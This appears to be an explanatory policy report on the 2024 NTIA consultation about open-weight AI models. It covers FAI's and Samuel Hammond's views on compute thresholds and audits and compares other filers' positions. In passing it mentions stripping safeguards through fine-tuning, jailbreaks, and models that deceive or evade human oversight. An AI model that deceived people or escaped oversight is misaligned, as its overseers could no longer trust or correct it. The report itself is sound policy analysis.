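# The Foundation for American Innovation's comment to NTIA on open-weight foundation models

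## The 2024 federal consultation on open-weight models

In early 2024 the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology-policy think tank, filed a comment with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NTIA had asked the public how the federal government should treat powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and for most purposes, whoever has them has the model. FAI's comment was one of more than three hundred. Others came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, university researchers, trade associations and privacy groups.

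Some developers, including Meta and the French company Mistral AI, had begun publishing the weights of large models, while others, most prominently OpenAI, kept theirs private. Supporters of publication argue that it prevents a few firms from controlling a valuable technology. Opponents worry that, at least for the most capable models, it gives anyone access to dangerous abilities and can't be reversed. The debate was still going on in August 2026, when Microsoft (2026) posted an industry letter in favour of open weights, on the ground that American leadership will depend on how widely AI spreads through the economy and not on any one frontier model (a model at or near the highest level of capability at the time).

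### Weights and what follows from releasing them

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers that determine which output a given input produces. To set them, a developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Architecture and training data also affect how well the model performs, but the finished weights already reflect their influence.

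A developer that keeps its weights private lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface that other software can call. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can refuse it, log it or close the user's account. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation, describes what changes as a result.

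Once a model's weights are public, anyone can modify it. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Without any new data, users can also store the weights at lower precision so that they run on cheaper hardware, remove the least important weights, or merge several models. These changes take far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to widen. Users can also apply the same techniques to remove a model's safeguards, for example by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and then share the altered copy with others.

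The developer also cannot recall the model or see what people do with it. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, can delete a file, but people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to take the file down. Companies that favour open weights acknowledge these limits. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the same letter that Microsoft posted, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse."

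Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines or on rented ones. A hospital or a bank can therefore use it without sending patient records or client accounts to the developer, but this privacy also makes misuse hard to spot. Authorities have somewhat more control over very large or heavily used models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators are subject to legal orders.

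Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models, either with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or, where the developer allows it, by fine-tuning the model through its programming interface. But the developer of a closed model can screen requests and fix weaknesses as they are found, and NTIA judged that these defences do not work reliably once the weights are released. Closed models therefore have an advantage on safeguards, though its size is uncertain. They have a clear advantage on recall, because the developer can switch them off, which is not possible once a model's weights are published.

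People often call open-weight models "open source", which is misleading. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Weights are a product of training, and reading them does not reveal how the developer made the model. Rebuilding it would require the training data and the training code, and many developers publish neither. According to ITIF's *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models* (2024), Meta's Llama 2, a well-known open-weight model at the time, was not truly open source because Meta did not reveal its training data. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), a filing from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also stressed the differences, though it credited open weights with some of the benefits of open-source software.

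Openness also comes in degrees. A developer can give weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages and watch for problems at each stage. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce. It can publish a base model and build a closed product on top of it. Lawmakers who distinguished only "open" from "closed" would have to decide where each of these cases falls.

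### The executive order behind the consultation

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI. Section 4.6 called for a study of open-weight models rather than a rule. It directed the Secretary of Commerce, working through NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to ask the public about the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and then to send the president a report with recommendations.

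White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contains the definition of that term, and a model has to meet every part of it:

- The developer trains the model on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns by predicting parts of the data, without human labels).
- The model has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that include its weights.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
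- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The text gives three examples of such danger. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

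The definition's words about easy modification matter a good deal for open weights. So does the sentence after the examples, which says that a model still meets the definition if its developer has added safeguards against the dangerous uses. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends on what it could do without its safeguards, which are easy to remove when the weights are open.

The size requirement was a worse fit. NTIA interpreted it as a minimum of 10 billion parameters but acknowledged that many highly capable open-weight models were smaller. Better training methods also let newer, smaller models match older, larger ones, so a fixed minimum would exclude a growing number of capable models. NTIA invited comments on models outside the definition too.

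Section 4.2, the binding part of the order, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies building these models to report their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the department wrote its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These limits are called compute thresholds. Section 4.2 required only reporting, so a company that had reported could still publish its weights.

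NTIA could not itself restrict the publication of model weights. It advises the president on telecommunications and information policy and, as the Reason Foundation (2024) pointed out in *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators*, "is not a policymaking body". Filers were trying to shape a recommendation, and any restriction would have had to come from Congress or an agency with regulatory authority.

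President Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI executive order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, as the law firm Wiley recorded in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Another White House order that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

### What NTIA asked

NTIA announced its request for public comment on February 21, 2024, and published it in the Federal Register on February 26, with a deadline of March 27. The 30-day comment period was short for a document with nine numbered questions and roughly forty sub-questions. On March 14, a group of trade associations asked for at least 60 more days, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024). NTIA evidently did not grant the extension, since NTIA (2024) announced on April 5 that it had received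 332 written comments, a figure it repeated in its July report. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362. Neither organisation explains the difference. The Open Source Initiative also summarised about thirty of the filings, but not FAI's.

NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), begins with how to define "open" and "widely available." NTIA acknowledged that neither term had an agreed meaning and asked whether the definition should depend on the number of recipients, suggesting 10,000 or one million entities as possible cut-offs. It also asked whether some forms of access, such as a web application or a copy on the user's own machine, carry more risk than others.

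Under the same heading, NTIA asked whether anyone could estimate the open–closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it, and whether the lag was growing or shrinking. If the lag is short, the capabilities of today's best closed model will soon be available to everyone, and officials have little time to prepare. If it is long, they can study a dangerous capability while only a few companies control it. Withers thought rising costs and growing secrecy might lengthen the lag. In its report, NTIA expected open-weight models to show similar capabilities "within months or years", which is too wide a range to plan around.

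In its question on risk, NTIA asked how the risks of widely available weights compare with those of private weights and with those of other software and information sources. This comparison is usually called marginal risk. In a filing dated the day of the deadline, Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, defined it as the extent to which open models increase risk relative to closed models or to existing technologies such as search engines.

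Suppose an open-weight model will explain how a certain toxin works. Its release adds no marginal risk if a closed model gives the same explanation or a web search turns it up in a minute. If closed models refuse and the public sources leave out a step that the open model supplies, the release does add risk, and the next question is how much.

Commenters generally accepted this framing, and NTIA built its report on it. NTIA also counted a future release only for what it added to the open-weight models already in circulation, because no policy can recall those. This is a sensible guide to what government can still affect, but if each release is only slightly more capable than the last, no single release ever adds much, however large the total becomes. NTIA partly guarded against this by adding that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It also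 admitted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a model should have stayed private may arrive only after its release.

NTIA's questions about benefits covered competition, innovation, scientific research and AI safety. In the request's background section, NTIA described open-weight models as a help to small businesses and universities, a check on concentrated access to the technology, and a tool for people resisting authoritarian regimes. It also listed harms, including mass disinformation, fake intimate images of real people, and attacks developed on an open model and then used against a closed one. On national security, NTIA asked how hostile states and other groups might exploit published weights and how the spread of such models could serve American interests.

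NTIA also asked whether the federal government should set measures of risk, write standards, support the release of weights, or restrict it. It asked whether sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub should refuse to host models that fail a safety standard, and who would write that standard. Other questions were whether any method exists for regaining control of weights that have already spread, how reliable it is, and whether a compute threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations would remain a useful marker of risk in the long term.

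### The Foundation for American Innovation

FAI began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, which held events for technologists and Washington policymakers. It later became Lincoln Network, and took its present name on April 25, 2023, as Graves and Johnson (2023) announced in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*. Its stated aim at the time was to develop "technology, talent, and ideas" for a freer and more abundant future. *FAI's 2023 Annual Report* (2024) states that FAI scholars testified before Congress six times in 2023, and that its policy team, which the economist Samuel Hammond had recently joined, took a leading part in AI policy. Hammond had written to NTIA about AI accountability in June 2023, and that December FAI filed against net neutrality rules at the Federal Communications Commission. Its main offices are now in Washington, and AI is one of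 its principal subjects. FAI's *About* page lists supporters ranging from conservative funders, such as the Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations, to the Hewlett and Knight foundations. The same page sets out an "Open Voice Policy", under which staff may disagree in public and FAI generally takes no positions as an institution, so a filing under its name is better evidence of its authors' views than of an institutional position.

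## What the Foundation for American Innovation argued

About a dozen searches found neither the text of FAI's 2024 comment nor any account of it, so its author, date and arguments are unconfirmed. The nearest evidence is a comment that Samuel Hammond, then a senior economist at FAI, sent to NTIA on June 12, 2023, for an earlier inquiry into AI accountability. That was eight months before the consultation on open weights. Hammond may have changed his mind by then, and someone else may have written the later comment.

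Hammond (2023), in *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, argued that government should keep its strictest tools, such as outside safety audits and licences, for the most powerful AI systems, especially ones that nobody had built yet. He wanted to leave existing systems mostly to existing law. He wrote in the first person and signed the comment himself.

Hammond wrote at length about which systems to regulate, what they cost to build, and how government should monitor the companies that can afford to build them. He said little about several other subjects of the 2024 consultation. He listed no benefits of open models, never mentioned China, and called trustworthy AI vital to national security without going into detail. He brought up the small number of leading developers only because it makes oversight easier, and did not discuss whether it was bad for competition.

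### Which systems to regulate

NTIA had taken a definition of "AI system" from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and broadened it to include automated systems that could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. Hammond objected that this definition covers nearly everything, since machines whose outputs influence some environment are "essentially ubiquitous." He proposed sorting systems by how general they are and how much risk they pose. Software for recommending content and software for processing unemployment claims are both narrow, but a mistake about someone's unemployment benefits does more harm. An AI that beats people at many video games is fairly general and fairly harmless, but a comparable system trained to compete with people in real life would be much riskier.

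Hammond thought risk alone was not a sufficient basis for regulation, because general systems can acquire abilities that narrow ones lack. Large language models learn statistical patterns in text, and he argued that making them bigger can produce new kinds of ability, including common-sense reasoning and deception. Rules written for particular uses, such as lending or hiring, could easily fail to cover a general system, since its developer can't list all its uses in advance.

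Hammond gave bias as one example. The Internal Revenue Service uses software to open audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. These claimants are audited at a high rate, which falls heavily on Black single mothers. Hammond blamed this partly on crude software, which he said selects their returns because they are simple enough for fixed rules to process. He argued that a language model could consider more context and also handle the complicated returns of the rich.

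This is a reasonable point, but the next one is weaker. Developers train language models on human ratings to make them more helpful and controllable, and this training made GPT-4's stated probabilities less accurate. Hammond called that loss of accuracy bias "in the most literal sense of the word." But someone worried about discrimination is concerned with whether a model treats people alike, and a model can do that even if it misjudges how likely its answers are to be true.

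Hammond thought GPT-4 and its rivals posed little risk to human life and could do a lot of good in health and education. Companies had barely begun to use them. He distinguished "horizontal" innovation, which spreads current models through the economy, from "vertical" innovation, which builds stronger ones. He worried that heavy rules on today's products would push investors from horizontal to vertical innovation, leaving society less time to prepare for systems that really are dangerous.

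This argument has some merit, but the opposite effect is also possible. Companies build stronger models largely to sell products that use them, so rules that make AI products less profitable also reduce the reward for building the next model. Hammond gave no evidence about which effect is larger.

His requests to regulators were also in some tension. He recommended prioritizing systems that pose "quantifiable risks to human life or well-being," but he wanted the strictest rules for systems that didn't exist yet, whose risks nobody could measure. He offered forecasts instead of measurements. Jeff Clune, an adviser at the AI company DeepMind, had given a 30% chance that by 2030 a single system would be able to do more than half of economically valuable human work. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, put "strong" artificial general intelligence with robotic abilities at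 2032. One of that forecast's tests was whether a robot could follow written instructions to assemble a scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equally hard.

Hammond knew that such dates looked implausible when robots still struggled to fold laundry. He replied that human-level language processing had also seemed many years away until it more or less arrived. That example shows that forecasters can underestimate the pace of progress, but it doesn't show that these particular forecasts were right. His proposal doesn't depend on their being right, though, because a modest chance of very powerful AI by 2030 may be reason enough to adopt a rule that affects only a handful of rich companies.

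### Open models and defensive technology

Hammond discussed open models only briefly, while criticising the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. He expected its licensing and certification requirements to slow commercial use of current language models while doing little to stop bad actors. Anyone could already get open-source image and language models good enough to make convincing deepfakes and spam, and he called these models "intrinsically resistant to regulation." He expected defensive technology, such as AI systems that verify whether something is genuine, to address their risks.

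Hammond acknowledged that defensive systems of this kind would need "continuous, adversarial refinement." If a company releases a tool that spots fake videos, for example, a forger can run new fakes through it, keep the ones that pass, and learn from them how to make more. The company then has to retrain the tool on the new fakes, and the cycle repeats.

The argument has two limits. First, it is about enforcement and gives no reason to think open models are good, so someone who wished they had never been released could accept every step. Second, it doesn't distinguish between copies of a model and the company that makes it. Government can't do much about files on thousands of private computers, but it can find a large AI company and forbid it to publish its next model. Open models are therefore much harder to regulate after release than before.

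Verification is also limited in that it helps with only some harms. It may help people recognise a fake video, but it does not stop a model from explaining how to make a toxin. Hammond made the claim about deepfakes and spam, not weapons. Elsewhere in the comment, he suggested that public institutions may need their own AI tools, including for cybersecurity, to keep up with new threats.

### The cost of training a frontier model

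Hammond's plan for stronger models depends on there being few companies to oversee, and he argued that high training costs limit their number. He put the cost of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, at around $4.6 million, a figure he attributed to OpenAI. For GPT-4, released in 2023, he gave an estimate of over $100 million (the published text leaves out the word "million"). He expected the next doubling in performance to multiply the total cost of training by 10 to 100, even with specialised hardware.

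Training costs rose about 22 times from GPT-3 ($4.6 million) to GPT-4 ($100 million), which is within the range of 10 to 100 times. At the same rate, the next model would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and the one after that $10 billion to $1 trillion. A well-funded start-up might be able to spend $4.6 million on training a model, but very few organisations can spend $1 billion, and perhaps only a few of the world's largest companies and some governments can spend more than $10 billion.

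The reason costs rise this way, according to Hammond, is that language models improve roughly with the logarithm of the computing power that goes into training them. In symbols, if *P* is performance and *C* is computing power, then

*P* = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub> *C*

where *a* and *b* are constants. Multiplying *C* by ten always adds the same amount, *b*, to performance. If ten times the computing power raises a model's test score from 50 to 60, then getting from 60 to 70 takes another ten times, or a hundred times the original amount. Equal improvements keep getting more expensive.

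"Doubling" is imprecise here. On a curve like this one, doubling a high score costs far more than doubling a low one, so no fixed multiple applies to every doubling. Hammond also didn't explain how he was measuring performance. But his conclusion still holds, because it only requires that each noticeable improvement at the frontier multiplies the cost.

NTIA later cited an estimate from the Center for a New American Security that training costs for leading models double about every ten months. At that rate, costs would rise tenfold in a little under three years and a hundredfold in about five and a half.

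The argument is only about who can train a frontier model from scratch, so it supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. If one of the few companies that can afford the training publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware to run the model can download and use it without paying to train it. Hammond noted that open-source models were "making rapid strides" but did not discuss this case.

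### A threshold near GPT-4

Hammond used the cost argument to propose that NTIA consider a special regulatory threshold based on the computing cost of matching or beating GPT-4 across a range of standard tests. Companies able to train models above this threshold would have to disclose that they intended to do so. They would also have to accept outside audits of their operational security and of the model's alignment, which roughly means whether it behaves as its developers intend.

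Computing power is a practical trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists. Officials could therefore hear about a powerful model months before anyone could use it. Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, though. Hammond called it a reasonable one but conceded that it would eventually stop being useful as training costs fell.

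The cost of building the best model in the world can rise tenfold or more, as Hammond argues earlier, while the cost of building one as good as last year's best falls because chips and training methods improve. This is awkward for a threshold tied to GPT-4. If the cost of matching GPT-4 halved every year, it would drop from $100 million to about $3 million in five years, which is less than Hammond's figure for GPT-3. A great many companies could then afford to cross the threshold.

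Hammond wanted officials to update the threshold as the computing power needed to match GPT-4 fell. The threshold would then still cover models with GPT-4's abilities, but the number of companies subject to it would soon grow well beyond a "handful", and he had defended the scheme partly because there would be few companies to watch. Officials could instead raise the threshold as the frontier advanced. That would keep the number of companies small, but it would exempt models that were once powerful enough to need an audit.

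Hammond expected the next five years, to about the middle of 2028, to be a turning point in the race to build transformative AI, and he told NTIA not to shy away from a framework "planned to obsolesce." The threshold is easier to defend as a temporary measure. But he didn't say what should replace it, and if he was right about the direction of AI progress, the systems available when it expired would be much more dangerous than GPT-4.

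President Biden's October 2023 executive order required less than Hammond had earlier asked for. Its reporting rule did not require companies to undergo outside audits, and its initial compute threshold was not tied to GPT-4's performance.

NTIA later sketched an approach that starts with the danger and works back to the model. In a weapons example in an appendix to its 2024 report, evaluators ask how much expertise a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials would be to buy. If it takes a specialised doctorate and materials from heavily regulated suppliers, the example suggests doing nothing. If an average adult could do it with materials from those same suppliers, it suggests restricting open weights, and access to closed models too, for particular classes of model. This comes much closer to measuring what people are afraid of. But evaluators need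 a model to test, so the approach would work better alongside Hammond's early disclosure than as a substitute.

### Open weights above the threshold

Hammond's views on open models are consistent with his plan for oversight as long as the two apply to different models. According to Hammond, open models in 2023 were good enough for spam and deepfakes, and society would have to defend itself against those. He expected the dangerous models to come later, from a few companies that government could watch. His views and his plan become hard to reconcile if one of those companies publishes its weights.

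Hammond's proposed duties depend on what a company can train, so a developer that published its models would have to disclose and accept audits just like one that kept them private. This is a strength of the proposal, because officials would learn about a powerful open model before its release, while they could still act.

Hammond did not say what should happen if a model failed its audit, or whether anyone could then stop the developer from publishing it. He named licensing as one of the strict tools to hold in reserve for the most powerful systems, and a licence could forbid publication, but he proposed only disclosure and audits.

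The audits also suit closed models better. Operational security protects weights from theft, which is of little use once the developer has published them. An alignment audit describes the model at the time of the audit. If someone later stripped the safeguards from a copy, that copy would fall far below the threshold when counted on its own. Foreign developers might be out of reach, since Hammond didn't explain how the rules would apply to a company that trained a model abroad and published it for Americans to download.

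None of these gaps is fatal, and Hammond could have closed most of them by adding that a company must pass an audit of the model with its safeguards removed before publishing weights above the threshold. That requirement would have restricted open weights, though, and he neither proposed nor ruled out such a restriction.

### Hammond and FAI in 2026

Hammond has since become FAI's chief economist and head of its AI work. His staff page, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* (2026), lists four recent pieces, one each on chip export controls, AI consciousness, and China's industrial policy for AI, and one titled "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". None of the titles mentions open weights. A short search found no FAI statement on the subject from 2025 or 2026, though there may well be one.

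In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), a letter to the leaders of the House of Representatives, Hammond and the other signers wanted Congress to use the annual defence bill to tighten controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They called American dominance in these chips "a national and economic security imperative".

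The letter fits the 2023 comment rather well. If computing power limits who can build the strongest models, then denying a rival chips should slow it down. But the letter could support either side of the debate over open weights, so it doesn't show which one Hammond takes. Someone who wants to keep China behind might oppose publishing the weights of the best American models, since Chinese companies could download them without paying for the training. Or they might favour publishing, so that the rest of the world builds on American models instead of Chinese ones.

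## What other filers argued and how FAI compares

Most of the roughly thirty filings that the Open Source Initiative summarised favoured open weights. This is weak evidence about the whole docket, because the organisation promotes open-source software and chose responses it found "compelling." The filings disagreed about how much government should regulate models. Databricks, a software company that had just announced an open model, wanted open weights allowed even for frontier models. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted government to label some models "high-risk" or "unacceptable-risk" based on test results.

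The more detailed filings mostly differed on what to do while the risks were uncertain. Some filers wanted to leave open weights unrestricted and punish misuse. Others wanted research before restrictions, or the same rules for every model, and a few wanted to keep the weights of the most dangerous models private.

### Against restricting open weights

Chilson and Whitehair (2024), of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, suspected that NTIA meant to sort models into "open" and "closed" and regulate each kind differently. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, they argued that any such line would be arbitrary. Meta's licence for Llama forbids certain uses, such as spam, while Mistral's standard software licence has no specific limits on use. Developers also differ in how much they disclose about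 their data and methods. Chilson and Whitehair would accept "open" as a description of any model whose weights the developer has posted somewhere freely accessible, but wanted the label to have little or no legal effect.

The difficulty of drawing the line is not a strong objection by itself, since laws often set cut-offs on a continuous scale. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, proposed a workable definition of "widely available", borrowed from tax rules for documents that charities must make public (Castro 2024). Weights would qualify if anyone could find and download them from the internet for free, however many people did.

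Chilson and Whitehair's better argument was that the line would be in the wrong place even if officials could draw it. They thought the risk from a general-purpose tool depends mainly on what people do with it. Castro agreed, using the example of image recognition, which has thousands of uses. He would rather the Department of Transportation write safety rules for self-driving cars than have anyone regulate image recognition in general. Chilson and Whitehair wanted government to act after the fact, by deterring and redressing concrete harms.

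This approach suits fraud or harassment, where a court can compensate the victim and punish the offender, but it works much less well for weapons. No court can undo a mass-casualty attack, and people who run a model on their own machines are hard to trace.

Chilson and Whitehair also pointed to the record of open-source software, citing one study that found open-source code in 96 percent of the code bases it examined and another that valued such software at more than $8 trillion. They wanted NTIA to start by presuming that open weights do more good than harm. The institute was building tools on Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, which let it run more experiments per donated dollar and avoid relying on companies whose policy positions it might oppose.

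Withers, filing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that this record may be a poor guide. With ordinary software, the main danger is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and publishing the code helps people find and fix it. With a powerful AI model, the person running it may be the attacker, and publishing the weights makes it easier to remove the safeguards.

Chilson and Whitehair's most distinctive argument was constitutional. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1996), a federal trial court in California held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code that someone publishes online. The court compared code to the roll of a player piano, which is still music even though only a machine reads it. Chilson and Whitehair reasoned that weights are similar because they communicate information to a computer. Developers would then have a protected interest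 in publishing them, and so would websites that host models. They also thought courts should apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for limits on speech, if the government required models to answer prompts in ways it preferred.

The analogy to speech is weaker for weights than for source code, because nobody can read weights to learn how something works, as programmers do with code. Even if the Constitution protected publishing weights, the government could still restrict it if it had a strong enough reason and kept the restriction narrow. But Congress would need to take the constitutional question seriously before it banned anyone from publishing a model.

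Castro took a practical lesson from the same period. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann created Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting messages and files. Its keys were much stronger than US export rules allowed, and the government investigated Zimmermann but eventually dropped the case. According to Castro, policymakers came to realise that the restrictions did nothing to keep encryption from criminals but made American users less secure and hurt American companies. He expected limits on open models to fail in the same way.

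The comparison with encryption is fair for models already in circulation. It's less convincing for a new frontier model, which, unlike Zimmermann's program, one programmer could not produce alone. Encryption also mostly protects the people who use it, whereas the worry about AI models is that their users might harm others.

In *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments*, filed for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Thierer (2024) was mainly concerned with foreign competition. He argued that American limits would bind only American developers, and that the greatest danger was for the United States to lack powerful open models of its own. He cited Falcon 180B, which a government-supported institute in Abu Dhabi released less than two months after Meta's Llama 2. Falcon had 2.5 times as many parameters. Parameter count is a poor measure of a model's ability, so Falcon's size didn't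 show that the United States had fallen behind. Thierer's argument about American limits doesn't depend on Falcon's size, though, because Congress can't stop a developer in Abu Dhabi from publishing a model.

Thierer opposed "arbitrary limitations" on what open models can do, and thought government should favour neither open nor closed systems. But he wanted developers, researchers and officials to write standards together and keep revising them, as they had with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework, with law as a backstop if other approaches failed. Careful developers can learn a good deal from voluntary standards, but careless ones can ignore them.

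### Research and common rules

Twenty-one scholars and practitioners made a more cautious case for openness in Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which they signed in a personal capacity. They thought there was too little evidence for NTIA to make a decisive recommendation about the risks, and they wanted any substantive requirements for developers to be based on substantial evidence of marginal risk.

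They proposed a five-part method for finding that evidence. An assessor first specifies the threat, meaning who would attack whom and how, and then identifies which attacks are already possible and which defences already exist. The assessor next looks for evidence that open models make things worse, considers how well defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. For phishing, for example, the assessor needs to know not only whether an open model writes convincing emails, but also whether closed models write them equally well, whether email filters would catch them, and whether writing the email was ever the hard part of the scam.

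The scholars asked government to carry out such assessments, fund research on them, and use them when buying AI systems. They also suggested that policymakers consider requiring developers to disclose information to government and the public. They thought sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented, were probably the most severe marginal risks at the time. They thought the best place to address these risks might be "downstream" of the weights, for example through better ways to trace how people use a model.

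Other filers warned against making developers liable for what other people do with their models. A company that publishes weights can't easily control its users, so such liability would fall hardest on open developers and favour large closed ones. That worry about competition is reasonable, but the same lack of control is the main reason to be careful about publishing a dangerous model, and a rule that ignored it would leave the people harmed to bear the losses.

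Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, also wanted government to study marginal risk, but they were more willing to support rules in the meantime. They proposed a common baseline of requirements for all foundation models, with no heavier burden on open ones. They reasoned that people will argue about the meaning of "open" for years, and lawmakers shouldn't have to wait for a resolution. To show how hard it is to classify models, they divided them into four levels of openness. They put Llama in the top level, for models that are transparent about their data sources, although Meta had not revealed Llama 2's training data. In a footnote, they conceded that Llama and Mixtral were hard to place and said regulation should not depend on such distinctions.

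Whether a common baseline is fair to open developers depends on what it requires. Any developer can publish test results, but only one that keeps its weights private can screen every request or withdraw a faulty model. A baseline that required screening would amount to a ban on open weights. If the baseline left screening out, government would give up a protection that closed developers can provide. Trivedi and Meysenburg mostly meant transparency and accountability duties, which open developers can meet.

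They objected to using computing power as a measure of risk, because a malicious developer could train a model just below a threshold and a malicious user could look for powerful models that fell under it. Their institute had signed a letter, drafted by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, that asked the government to develop measures of risk not based solely on computing power. According to a press account on its website, the R Street Institute also signed the letter, which called for caution over export controls.

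### Limits on the most dangerous models

The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) mainly recommended developing better methods of monitoring and forecasting when highly capable AI might arrive, and preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The first would support the second, because nobody can recall weights after release, so a restriction has to be in place beforehand, and officials need some warning to prepare it. The effect on developers depends on which models count as high-risk. A definition limited to models that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction would affect few developers, while one that included every model useful to scammers would cover nearly all models.

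The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, proposed a stricter test. It hoped to set a precedent that developers of future systems release weights only if one can be confident that this won't cause significant harm. MIRI thought powerful future systems would require a far better understanding of how models work inside, and far better methods for reducing risk, than researchers had.

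When evidence is thin, this test leads to the opposite result from the one the Stanford HAI signatories proposed. If nobody knows whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, Stanford HAI's standard lets the developer publish it because government lacks the evidence to intervene. MIRI's test rules out publication because the developer can't be confident enough that the model is safe. The choice between them should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A mistaken restriction slows research and protects large companies from competition, but government can lift it later, whereas a mistaken release is permanent. That favours MIRI's test for models that might plausibly help kill large numbers of people. For most other models it is too strict, since hardly any useful technology could pass it.

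Withers thought open weights had real benefits, but doubted that these favoured the United States, since people in every country can download the same files. Countries with weaker models gain the most from copying stronger ones. A Chinese laboratory could also download a model that American export controls on chips might have prevented it from training.

Withers also warned that a government could fine-tune an open model on its own collection of training material for sophisticated cyberattacks, such as working exploits and notes on how someone developed them. Because most of this material is not public, a developer could easily miss the risk, and the fine-tuned model might be much more dangerous than the one the developer tested. Withers therefore wanted the US government to assess regularly whether its adversaries hold such data.

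Withers suggested a compromise, which he called "potentially attractive" as long as the United States stayed ahead. The government would encourage the spread of American models that are about as good as China's or slightly better, and discourage the spread of the most advanced ones. Chinese developers might then rely on American designs instead of inventing their own, while gaining little they couldn't already build. Since he proposed discouraging releases rather than banning them, Withers was preparing for limits on the most advanced models more than demanding them.

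The compromise has two weaknesses. Officials would need an accurate and current estimate of what Chinese models can do, and if China caught up, there would be no models left to hold back. The compromise also measures danger only by comparison with China. A model no better than its Chinese equivalents might still be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist group that can't train its own.

### Comparison with FAI's 2023 view

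The comparison below uses Hammond's June 2023 comment, so it shows FAI's 2023 view only.

| | FAI in 2023 | Against restrictions | Evidence or common rules | Limits on dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrict weights now?** | Proposed no restriction | No | No | Center for AI Policy: yes, for high-risk models. Withers: discourage release of the most advanced |
| **Allow restriction later?** | Neither proposed nor ruled out | Thierer: law only as a backstop. Castro: other remedies are almost always better | Stanford HAI: new duties need substantial evidence. Trivedi and Meysenburg: same rules for open and closed models | Yes. MIRI: release only with confidence that no significant harm will follow |
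| **What should government monitor?** | Companies' plans to train models at or above GPT-4's level, with outside audits | Harmful uses, and cases where open models add serious risk | Marginal risk, and misuse by foreign governments | Progress toward highly capable AI, and adversaries' private data |
| **How does China enter?** | Not mentioned | It would fill the gap left by American restrictions | Trivedi and Meysenburg: its government would distrust American models | Withers: open weights weaken chip controls |

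Hammond sided with the opponents of restricting weights in the near term, but for a different reason. Chilson, Whitehair and the Stanford HAI signatories valued open models in their own right, whereas Hammond argued only that the existing ones were too hard to regulate.

Hammond differs most from the filers who opposed restrictions in what he wanted government to monitor. They wanted it to watch what people do with AI, while he wanted it to know what the largest developers were planning before they started training. Stanford HAI's signatories suggested disclosure requirements that would partly serve this goal, but they wanted strong evidence before imposing substantive duties, whereas Hammond relied mainly on forecasts.

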